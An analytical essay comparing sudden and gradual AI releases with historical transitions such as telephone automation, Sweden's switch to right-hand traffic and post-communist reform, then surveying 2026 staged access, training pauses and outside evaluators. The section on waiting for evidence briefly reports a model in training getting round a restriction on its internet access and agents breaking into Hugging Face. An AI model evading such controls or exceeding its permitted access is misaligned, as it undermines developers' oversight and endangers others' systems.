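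In the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was about 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. It cannot continue indefinitely, as they acknowledge. Personal computers date from 1973 and took about 14 years to reach the average country. If the lag had kept shrinking from there by 4.3 years per decade, it would have reached zero for a technology invented in about 2006.

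Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend this research to 31 technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper. They find that the lag averages 41 years and ranges from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 119 for steam and motor ships. Some recent technologies have also spread slowly. Solar power took 56 years and electric cars took 37.

Part of this contrast comes from the choice of start date. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype in 1973, but they date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after the engineering was finished. They also count everyone a 4G network covers, including people who don't use it. The two-year lag for 4G therefore shows that companies can put up masts quickly, but it doesn't show that a society can adapt to a new technology in two years.

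These lags run from a technology's invention to a country's first real use of it, so they miss most of the adjustment, which comes later. Developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as rich ones do. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones had shorter lags in first use but larger differences in intensity.

Some countries have adopted new technologies quickly without obvious ruin. Comin and Hobijn find that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were often slower than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies invented before 1950, but adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did. Their income per person grew by around 6% a year between 1960 and 1995, enough to multiply it nearly eightfold. This is evidence against a simple rule that faster change does more harm, although average income does not show who lost out. Unlike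 anyone adopting frontier AI, these countries could also learn from others that had already used the technologies. A planner in Seoul could see which roads, power stations and schools a factory would need.

### What changes when the technology improves within months

All these technologies reached the public gradually, because inventors sold them while still improving them. They caused harm anyway, so gradual arrival was not enough to prevent it. It might still have been better than a single large release, but none of these technologies was released all at once, so these cases cannot show what would have happened.

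Earlier technologies also improved far more slowly than AI does. The cost of steam power halved between 1870 and 1910. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which would halve the computing power needed for a given performance in under eight months. Crafts remarks that steam had "no equivalent to Moore's Law", the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Computing did follow Moore's Law, and it added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, compared with steam's peak of 0.38. However, perhaps 0.2 points of the computing figure come from a more generous method of measuring price falls.

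Steam power sped up its own development only slightly. Engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, which helped keep fuel cheap, but people still had to work out the theory of heat and design the boilers. By contrast, an AI system that does AI research takes over some of the inventing.

A mill owner in 1850 could also build around an engine and expect it to stay useful for years, but few buyers of AI can expect the same. The historical lags are therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take to absorb. They combine the time a technology needed to become good with the time people needed to rebuild around it, and AI may drastically shorten the first but barely shorten the second.

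Much of the adjustment to earlier technologies began only after people had started using them. The earlier model of the adjustment gap assumed that people adjust at a constant 10 points a year. Suppose instead that they adjust faster once they see the need, so that from the first release, the difference between their speed and the frontier's halves in a fixed time. The frontier advances by 40 points a year for two years, and the developer makes either one release at the end or a continuous stream of very small ones. These figures are invented, like those in the original model.

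| Time for adjustment speed to close half its distance to the frontier's pace | Gap after one release | Gap after a stream of small releases | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never does | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 years | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| 1 year | 80 | 32.5 | 47.5 |

If investment responds quickly, small releases help much more than the original model implied, and acceleration strengthens the case for them. They would save only 29 points if the frontier advanced by 20 a year. But Britain's investment took decades to respond, and at that sort of speed revising the model makes almost no difference. Small releases start the adjustment earlier, but two years is too short for most of it to happen.

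Britain could catch up because technical progress sped up once and then held steady for most of a century. If AI speeds up its own development, the pace will keep rising. Suppose it doubled every year. Even if people closed half their distance to the frontier every year, their speed of adjustment would settle at half the frontier's speed, and the gap would grow by more each year. If closing half the distance took 20 years, their speed would settle at about 5% of the frontier's.

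## Past changes made at a stroke and in steps

Some past changes help us compare one large step with several small ones, because people made them overnight or had to choose between the two approaches. Steam and electricity are less useful for this comparison because nobody introduced them all at once.

### Telephone exchanges, one city at a time

In 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T was the country's largest employer and owned most of its telephones. Its regional companies were starting to replace operators with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened to these operators, and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators, in *Answering the Call of Automation*.

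A telephone company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dial service, because it had to get permission from regulators, hand out dial telephones and print new directories. The changeover then took a few minutes. Across the United States, however, the change took almost 60 years. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all of them only in 1978. Most operators therefore experienced one large change, although the country as a whole changed in many small steps.

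Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where AT&T usually converted all subscribers to mechanical switching at once. By 1940 it had converted 261 of these cities. They compared the converted cities, before and after the change, with cities of similar size that still had operators. Large cities generally converted first because manual switching became unmanageable as the number of subscribers grew, but the dates were partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, converted in 1939.

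Women are hard to follow through old census records because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogists' online family trees to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working had moved into occupations that paid about 5% less, relative to operators in cities that had not converted.

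Younger women fared better. The number working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city converted, but the share of young women with jobs did not measurably change. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before. The youngest were more likely to take jobs as waitresses, which paid less. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out with much confidence that the lost operator jobs were never replaced, but nothing suggests a loss larger than that. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after a conversion, so how well they did elsewhere probably depended on other employers hiring.

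Converting in stages might have been easier on operators than converting in a single night. Telephone companies did convert larger cities one exchange at a time, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in young women's employment there either. But they tracked existing operators only in the smaller cities, so their study can't show whether a staged conversion was better for these women, who had the most to gain from a slower change.

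Staggering the change across cities probably helped the operators. In 1933 the US Women's Bureau published a survey of 78 displaced operators. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some in other cities, and 33 had found work in other industries. AT&T expected dial equipment to replace up to 80% of operators in large cities. If it had converted the whole country in one night in 1920, it could have put more than 100,000 women out of work at once, with no manual exchanges left where they could find work.

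AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate its telephone switching with technology developed in the 1880s, as Feigenbaum and Gross recount in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2021). It converted each place when the growing network made manual switching too expensive there, not for the operators' sake. An AI developer has no such financial reason to reach Lawrence 15 years before Lowell, since it can offer a new model in both on the same day.

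### Sweden moves to the right

At 5 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, Sweden's traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right. Changing in small steps would have been much worse than changing all at once. If a share *p* of drivers keep right and the rest keep left, two oncoming drivers meet on the same side of the road with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is zero before anyone has changed and after everyone has, but 18% when a tenth of drivers have changed and 50% when half have. Changing one region at a time would have moved the danger to the boundaries between regions.

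Preparing for Sweden's switch to right-hand driving, by contrast, took four years. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, a report by the American highway official Baldwin, describes how the authorities put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and painted white road markings while drivers still followed the yellow ones. Bus companies bought vehicles with doors on both sides. With most of this done in advance, traffic had to stop for only five hours in most of the country. The longest stop, in Stockholm, was 28 hours.

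The planners also considered letting drivers practise, but experiments suggested that this would do more harm than good. In simulations, people who drove on the left, then on the right, then on the left again made more mistakes than people who had never tried the right. A survey of Swedes who had driven abroad supported this finding. The Swedish experiments suggest that early experience, which Altman expects to prepare people, can instead confuse them when they still need their old habits. With AI, people who have learned that a weak system's mistakes are easy to spot may expect the same of a system whose mistakes are harder to spot.

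Accidents did not rise, though many had feared they would. There were 125 on the first Monday, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Dagen H* (2011). Baldwin reports that over the first two months fatal accidents were far below the seasonal average and total accidents were about average, although more cyclists and moped riders were hurt in the first few weeks.

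This does not show that driving on the right was safer. The authorities had lowered speed limits, nearly 150,000 volunteers were helping pedestrians at busy crossings, and people were more careful. Insurance claims fell by 40% at first, but the Adam Smith Institute's *When Sweden switched driving lanes* says accidents returned to their earlier level within six weeks. The Daily Omnivore says this took up to two years.

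People also kept adjusting long after the roads had changed in a single step. The average driver lapsed into left-hand habits at least once, and about twice as many pedestrians as before looked the wrong way first. Low speeds and volunteers made these mistakes less dangerous.

Officials' estimate of the cost of the change rose while Sweden waited, from $3.2 million in 1943 to $43 million in 1959 and $120 million by 1967. Some of the increase was inflation, but Sweden also had many more vehicles and roads to convert. A change that everyone has to make together gets harder as more people come to depend on the old arrangement.

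A single change is therefore best when everyone must switch together and people can finish most of the preparation beforehand. Sweden also had the advantage of knowing exactly what it was switching to, because the rest of continental Europe already drove on the right.

AI seldom meets these conditions. Two firms can use different models without interfering with each other, and nobody can fully prepare for a system whose abilities are still unknown. Computer security comes closest, because organisations can repair their software before a model's release. This is a reason to prepare thoroughly before releasing a model that can find software flaws, but not to withhold weaker models that can't.

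### Market reform after communism

Poland's leaders had a more difficult choice in 1989, when Solidarity, a trade union turned political movement, came to power in an economy with very high inflation and empty shops. The economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs advised Solidarity to make "a sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy". In *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (1989), they predicted sharp price changes, followed within months by stable prices and an end to shortages.

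In *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (1990), Lipton and Sachs argued that market reforms depended on one another, so each would work badly alone. Freeing prices does little good if a state monopoly can charge what it likes, and competition from imports requires a currency that people can exchange. That currency loses its value if the government keeps printing money to rescue failing firms. Lipton and Sachs also thought a new government had only a short time to act before opposition grew.

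Delay can itself do harm. *The Soviet Economic Crisis*, a memorandum written after Soviet output had fallen sharply in 1990, called for reforms within a few months. People and firms were hoarding goods, and domestic trade was turning into barter. A half-reformed economy can work worse than either a planned or a market economy, much as traffic is worse when some cars drive on the left and others on the right than when all keep to the same side.

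The best-known argument for reforming in steps starts from uncertainty about the results. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, model a government that chooses the speed and order of its reforms when neither it nor the public knows whether the programme will succeed or who will gain from it.

An invented example shows why a reform can be easier to start in steps. Suppose voters think a programme is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 12, and they cannot undo it once it is complete. On average they expect to lose 1, so they reject it. Suppose instead that the government begins with half of the programme, which reveals whether the whole would succeed. Voters lose 2 while the reform is half finished, and another 1 if they undo it. If the whole would succeed, they complete it and gain 8 overall. If it would fail, they undo the first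 half and lose 3. On average they expect to gain 2.5, so they agree to begin.

The result depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive and how much each month of waiting costs. In the example, steps are better than a single jump if the half-finished stage costs less than 5.5. If the evidence takes six months and each month costs 0.5, the stage costs 3 and steps are better. If the economy is deteriorating three times as fast, the stage costs 9 and the jump is better, provided that the country cannot stay as it was. So people who agree that learning is valuable can still disagree about steps, if one of them thinks the economy will deteriorate too much before the evidence arrives.

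Dewatripont and Roland also recommend ordering reforms so that each creates supporters for the next. Reforming in steps can encourage investment too, because a firm that fears the government will reverse everything has good reason to wait. In the 1993 version of their paper, they add that this investment can make reforms harder to reverse.

A reform can also lose support because its first step succeeds. Suppose 60 out of 100 people will gain from a programme, but nobody knows which 60. Everyone has a 60% chance of gaining, so everyone may vote for it. If the first step then identifies 40 of the winners, only 20 of the remaining 60 people can still gain. Their chance has fallen to one in three, and they are a majority, so they can stop the rest of the programme.

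Both sides in this debate wanted reforms to last. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that fast reformers hoped to constrain later governments, while gradual reformers hoped to build support at every stage. With AI, such lock-in is a danger, because the supporters each release creates may press for the next one even when the developer should stop.

Poland, Russia and China each combined fast and slow reforms, though people usually compare the two strategies by citing Poland and Russia as examples of fast reform and China as the example of gradual reform.

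| Country | What changed quickly | What changed slowly | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Most prices, foreign trade and the currency, in January 1990 | The sale of large state firms | Fell by nearly a fifth in two years, then passed its 1989 level by about 1996 |
| Russia | Most prices in January 1992, and the ownership of many state firms by 1994 | Energy prices, and cheap credit to failing firms | Fell by about 40% between 1990 and 1998 |
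| China | Farming, which passed from collectives to households between 1979 and 1983 | Industrial prices and state firms | Grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978 |

China's slow reforms were the kind Dewatripont and Roland argue for. State factories sold a fixed quota at the planned price and anything above it at the market price, so the market could grow without immediately forcing factories to close. The government also tested foreign investment in a few special zones before allowing it more widely. But not all the reforms were slow. Almost all Chinese farms changed systems within about four years.

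The countries also started from very different positions. About seven in ten Chinese workers were farmers in 1978, so new factories could find workers without the state firms having to shrink first. In Russia only about one worker in seven was a farmer, and most people already worked for the state. The Soviet Union also broke up just as Russia's reforms began, and Russia lost many of its trading links. Poland had the prospect of joining the European Union, and Western governments forgave about half of Poland's debt to them.

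Governments also tended to choose a jump when their economies were already collapsing, so some of the fall in output that followed would have happened anyway. Official statistics make the fall look worse than it was, because planned economies counted goods that nobody wanted. Poland's shortages largely ended within months, as Lipton and Sachs had promised, but prices still rose by about 70% in 1991, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 16% by the end of 1993. The comparison doesn't show whether steps are better in general, but it suggests choosing a speed separately for each part of a change.

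### The China shock

China's reforms eventually became a shock for other countries. Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of American spending in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets in the United States, only some of which made the kinds of goods China exported. To separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries.

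They found that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. A later study by the three economists and two colleagues estimated the total loss between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs, including those at suppliers and local businesses.

Although these imports were not a technology that someone released, a furniture worker whose employer loses its customers to a Chinese factory is in much the same position as one whose employer automates her job. The change was also fast without being sudden. Imports rose year after year, and China had negotiated for 15 years before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but the small yearly steps and long warning did not prevent the damage.

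Imports from China grew by about $114 per worker each year in the 1990s and by about $263 each year between 2000 and 2007, so the two periods can be compared to see whether speed itself did harm. In the simplest version of their analysis, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.9 percentage points in the earlier period and 0.7 in the later one. The faster period did more damage because more imports arrived, but each dollar of imports did no more harm than before. This is evidence against harm rising more steeply than the size of the shock, at least for factory jobs in the short run.

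Growth in imports from China levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed areas were still depressed in 2019. Few people had moved to places with more work, though economists had expected them to.

*Places versus People* (2025), which they wrote with two other economists, found that the number of jobs in these areas more than recovered after 2010. Most of the new jobs went to young adults and immigrants, in fields such as health care, education and retail. Few former factory workers moved into them. The telephone operators' history was similar. The local economy adjusted mainly because employers hired newcomers, and many of the people who lost their jobs never recovered.

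If places adjust mainly through newcomers, the speed of a change should be compared with the length of a working life. Over 40 years, most workers can retire from the old occupation and their children can train for a new one, but if the change takes ten years, most workers are still in the old occupation when it ends. Spreading AI releases over two years instead of making one at the end would change little for a 45-year-old accountant, although it might help a student who has not yet chosen a career.

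These studies compare areas with each other, so they show that exposed places fell behind the rest, not that the whole country became poorer. Consumers everywhere gained from cheaper goods, and some firms expanded because they could buy cheaper parts.

In trade policy, too, a plan for gradual change ended in a jump. In 1995 rich countries began to phase out their limits on imports of textiles and clothing over ten years. They could choose which products to free first and mostly picked ones that hardly mattered, leaving 49% of trade by volume until the final day, 1 January 2005. Chinese exports then surged, and the United States and the European Union imposed new limits within months. A schedule of small steps protects people only if the early steps include some of the difficult changes. A developer would repeat the mistake if it released many harmless models and then one with dangerous new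 abilities.

### Which conditions hold for AI

Faster progress mostly makes steps less useful, because it leaves less time between them. A displaced worker, for example, may find that AI has reached her second occupation before she has finished training for it. Faster progress does not make AI more like Sweden's switch to driving on the right, because it neither forces people to switch together nor makes clear what they are switching to.

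| Condition | Favours | Where it mattered | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must switch together | One change | Swedish traffic | Rarely, since people can use different models side by side |
| People know in advance what they are switching to | One change | Swedish traffic | No |
| People can finish preparing beforehand | One change | Swedish roads, dial exchanges | Partly. They can repair software early, but not retrain for unknown jobs |
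| The halfway stage is costly | One change | Mixed traffic, the Soviet economy in 1990 | Partly. A weaker model is useful alone, but selling it may feed a race |
| An early step shows whether the next will work | Steps | China's special zones | Partly, for harms that appear quickly and recur in stronger models |
| People can undo a step | Steps | Reforms with uncertain results | Partly. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not published weights |
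| Different places can change at different times | Steps | Telephone exchanges | Only if the developer restricts access |
| Newcomers can choose other work before the change is complete | Steps spread over decades | Telephone operators, factory towns | Only if adoption is slow |

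## Staged access and conditions for release

A developer has two options between releasing every system promptly and withholding them all until the end. It can give a few customers access first (staged access), or it can refuse to take the next step until it has evidence that the step is safe. Developers did both in 2026, mainly because their models had become so good at breaking into computers.

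### Who gets in first

OpenAI staged a release as early as February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, according to The Decoder. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected researchers.

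Anthropic was stricter with Claude Mythos Preview, limiting it on 7 April 2026 to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared how others might use the model's hacking abilities. Two days later, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a security product for a small set of partners.

The US government requested the June restriction on GPT-5.6. The request grew out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

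In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI defines this as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

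| Model | Who got access first | When the restricted stage ran | What happened meanwhile | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone got the smallest version, and selected researchers got larger ones | February to November 2019 | Researchers studied misuse and ways to detect machine-written text | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but outsiders copied the full model before the last stage |
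| Claude Mythos Preview | Handpicked technology and security companies | From April 2026 | These companies could look for flaws before criminals had a similar tool | By Amodei's account, policymakers began to take the danger seriously |
| GPT-5.6 | A short list of trusted partners | June and July 2026 | The government approved access customer by customer | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | From 3 September 2026, with wider access planned within days | OpenAI kept the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers | Unclear |
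| Gemini 4 Argon | A restricted group chosen by Google | From 30 September 2026 | Google went on to release other Gemini 4 models | Unclear |

Some of these restrictions depend on who the user is and may have no end date. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a programme for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend important software. Members get models that refuse fewer security requests than the public versions. In June OpenAI made one of these models, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, but still offered it only to vetted companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

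Staged access lets the public get used to a new model's writing, coding and advice while the developer withholds the abilities that criminals want most, so the developer doesn't have to release or withhold everything at once. It works only while the public model keeps refusing requests for those abilities, and it favours organisations that the developer knows. A large bank is likely to be approved for access to them, but the small firm that looks after a rural hospital's computers may not be.

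### The argument over GPT-2

It is hard to tell whether any of these stages prevented harm. If nothing goes wrong, the restriction may have worked, or the model may have been harmless anyway.

In 2025, OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "outsized caution," but Brundage defended it as reasonable given what people knew in 2019.

In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could therefore use an equivalent model for the last ten weeks of OpenAI's staged release, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests that GPT-2 was probably fairly harmless and that the delay did not prevent widespread abuse. But nobody could have known this in February, so Brundage's defence of the decision still holds.

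GPT-2 is also an odd example of staged access, because OpenAI had trained all four versions before it announced any of them. The release was a small experiment in incremental deployment, in which the public received progressively stronger versions while selected researchers had early access to the strongest.

### How long the advantage lasts

Restricting access during a staged release protects the public only until somebody else offers the same capability without the restriction. An unrestricted copy of GPT-2 appeared after about six months.

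Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this period an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. It starts when a frontier developer first reaches a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner argued that attempts to stop the spread permanently would fail, because the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly. She wanted governments and companies to use the buffer to prepare.

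Its length depends on how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average gap at about three months. That December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put it at four to eight months. Both figures are for general capability, and the lag in hacking could be different. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American laboratories were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Many of the best Chinese models are open.

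The time defenders need varies widely, but the rules of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, give a rough benchmark. Project Zero gives a developer 90 days to fix a flaw, and usually gives users another 30 days to install the fix before it publishes the details. The table subtracts this total, about four months, from each estimate of the buffer. A negative number means that criminals get the capability before the repairs are finished.

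| Estimate of the lag | Months to spare now | If followers advance twice as fast | If repair is also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 3 months | −1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 4 to 8 months | 0 to 4 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |
| Amodei on Chinese models, 6 to 12 months | 2 to 8 | −1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |

On the middle estimate, defenders now finish just in time or with a few months to spare. If followers speed up but repair does not, defenders finish just in time at best.

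The calculation assumes that defenders get the model on the day it first reaches the capability. If the developer tests it privately for two months first, defenders lose those two months. This is a good reason to give defenders access early, even to a model that the developer may never sell.

The table also assumes that followers stay the same number of capability points behind, so they reach the leader's current level sooner when they move faster. If only the leader accelerates, however, the buffer grows. Suppose a developer starts with a 5-point lead, or a six-month buffer, and advances 40 points in a year while its followers advance 10. It ends the year 35 points ahead, and followers still advancing 10 points a year would need three and a half years to reach that level. Defenders would have plenty of time, but one company would have abilities that nobody outside it could match or easily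 check.

The lag seems to have shrunk so far. Epoch estimated it at about a year in November 2024, but used a different method, so the actual drop may be smaller than the difference between the two figures. Staged access may itself slow followers down, because some of them train their models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), which they cannot do without access to that model.

Repair can speed up too. Anthropic said in November that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. But Anthropic controls those systems and has the best tools. A hospital has to wait for the maker of its scanner to issue a fix, and then for a day when it can switch the scanner off. If AI cut the time to write a fix from 90 days to 10 and the hospital still took six months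 to install it, the whole repair would still take a little over six months, down from nine.

Faster progress can also make these periods overlap. If a dangerous new ability appears with every 10 points of progress, defenders face one a year at the slower pace and one every three months at the faster pace. At the faster pace, a repair that takes six months would always have to share staff with another. Pachocki described the situation in September as a "narrow window" in which to secure critical systems with the best models available. The window helps only with harms that repairs can prevent, which excludes most job losses.

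### Waiting for evidence

Staged access usually follows at least a rough schedule. The alternative is to set a condition and wait until the system meets it. Alexander's advice to release one system and then wait until society has adapted is one version of this approach, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit is the formal version. In 2026, developers began to apply such conditions to their own work.

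After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence from smaller runs of how the model would behave. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round a restriction on its internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same month it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites Wall Street Journal reporting.

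Anthropic followed in November. It delayed training its next model, and it also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it was better at spotting misuse.

| Decision in 2026 | What the developer held back | What would end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of models meant for release | Two weeks of work on safeguards |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Evidence from smaller runs. The run restarted on 28 August |
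| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days of safety and security work |
| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing. OpenAI dropped the release |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Progress on security and alignment, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse |
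| Anthropic, November | Use of a new frontier model in AI research | 14 days |

The effect of these decisions depends on whether they delay training or release. Delaying only the release widens the gap between insiders and the public, whereas delaying training holds back the frontier itself. By this measure, the training decisions did more to help a society that is short of time, although they were brief. At 40 points a year, 11 days of progress amounts to 1.2 points and six weeks to 4.6.

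In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would be modelled on the *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In November, OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and accepted that requiring stronger evidence would slow its releases.

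This partly answers Brundage's complaint that OpenAI's 2025 policy favoured release unless someone could prove immediate danger, because the developer now has to argue that continuing is safe. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft.

### A fixed wait and a moving one

Amodei's proposals combine dates and conditions. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement,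 and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve its successors. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes the CEO comparing it to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt, because a fixed wait slows a fast development cycle much more than a slow one. If a developer takes 12 months to build each generation with the help of the last, a three-month wait stretches the cycle to 15 months, and the pace falls by a fifth. If AI shortens the work to one month, the same wait stretches the cycle to four months, and the pace falls by three quarters. Even if research becomes faster still, the developer cannot complete more than four generations a year.

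Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would have a much smaller effect, reducing 12 generations a year to about eight in the fast case. Both calculations overstate the effect, because the previous model can continue doing research during the wait and Anthropic exempts safety work.

The effect also depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI assistance, but Exame reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's 2026 acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If both are right, a rule about using AI in research would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI.

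Another weakness of a fixed wait is that it may end before the evidence appears. Fourteen days would have been enough to notice GPT-4o's flattery, but even 90 days would probably be too short to detect emotional reliance.

Amodei's fifth principle ties the pace of development to progress in safeguards. It would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a more capable model if the company's safety measures had not improved to match.

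How much such a rule slows progress depends on how fast the frontier would move without it. Suppose developers need six months to gather the evidence for each 10 points of progress, so the rule allows 20 points a year. If the frontier would advance only 10 points a year, the rule causes no delay. If it would advance 40, the rule halves the pace, and a rival that ignores the rule gains 20 points a year on developers who follow it. Conditions are therefore easiest to accept when they cause little delay, and the pressure to relax them grows as progress speeds up.

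### Who judges the evidence

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The decision-makers at every stage belong to the company that a delay would hurt.

Outside evaluators could make this more credible. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their access to unreleased models, training data and the staff responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers.

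The terms limit what the public will learn. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give them the access of an employee. The arrangement is still better than relying on the company's word alone, especially as Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

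Amodei would go further and make testing compulsory. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out the tests, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan then depends entirely on the regulator. He says Amodei never discusses how to align the officials with the power to shut AI down, despite discussing at length how to align AI itself. He also expects the rules to keep out newcomers, because only large laboratories can afford to comply.

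Le Pogam's worry about officials is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to executives, who have more money at stake. Splitting the work would reduce both problems. Evaluators could publish their findings, a regulator could decide on release, and courts could deal with harm that both missed.

### If rivals do not wait

A developer that waits alone may only fall behind. With this in mind, Anthropic dropped a promise in February 2026 to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

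A company would understandably want this exception, since a pause that hands the lead to a careless rival might make everyone less safe. But if every leading company adopted the same rule while they were all within a few months of each other, none would ever have to pause.

In November Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The six-week delay equals half of a three-month lead over American rivals, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six to twelve months he gave for China. Meanwhile Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors were not alarmed, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

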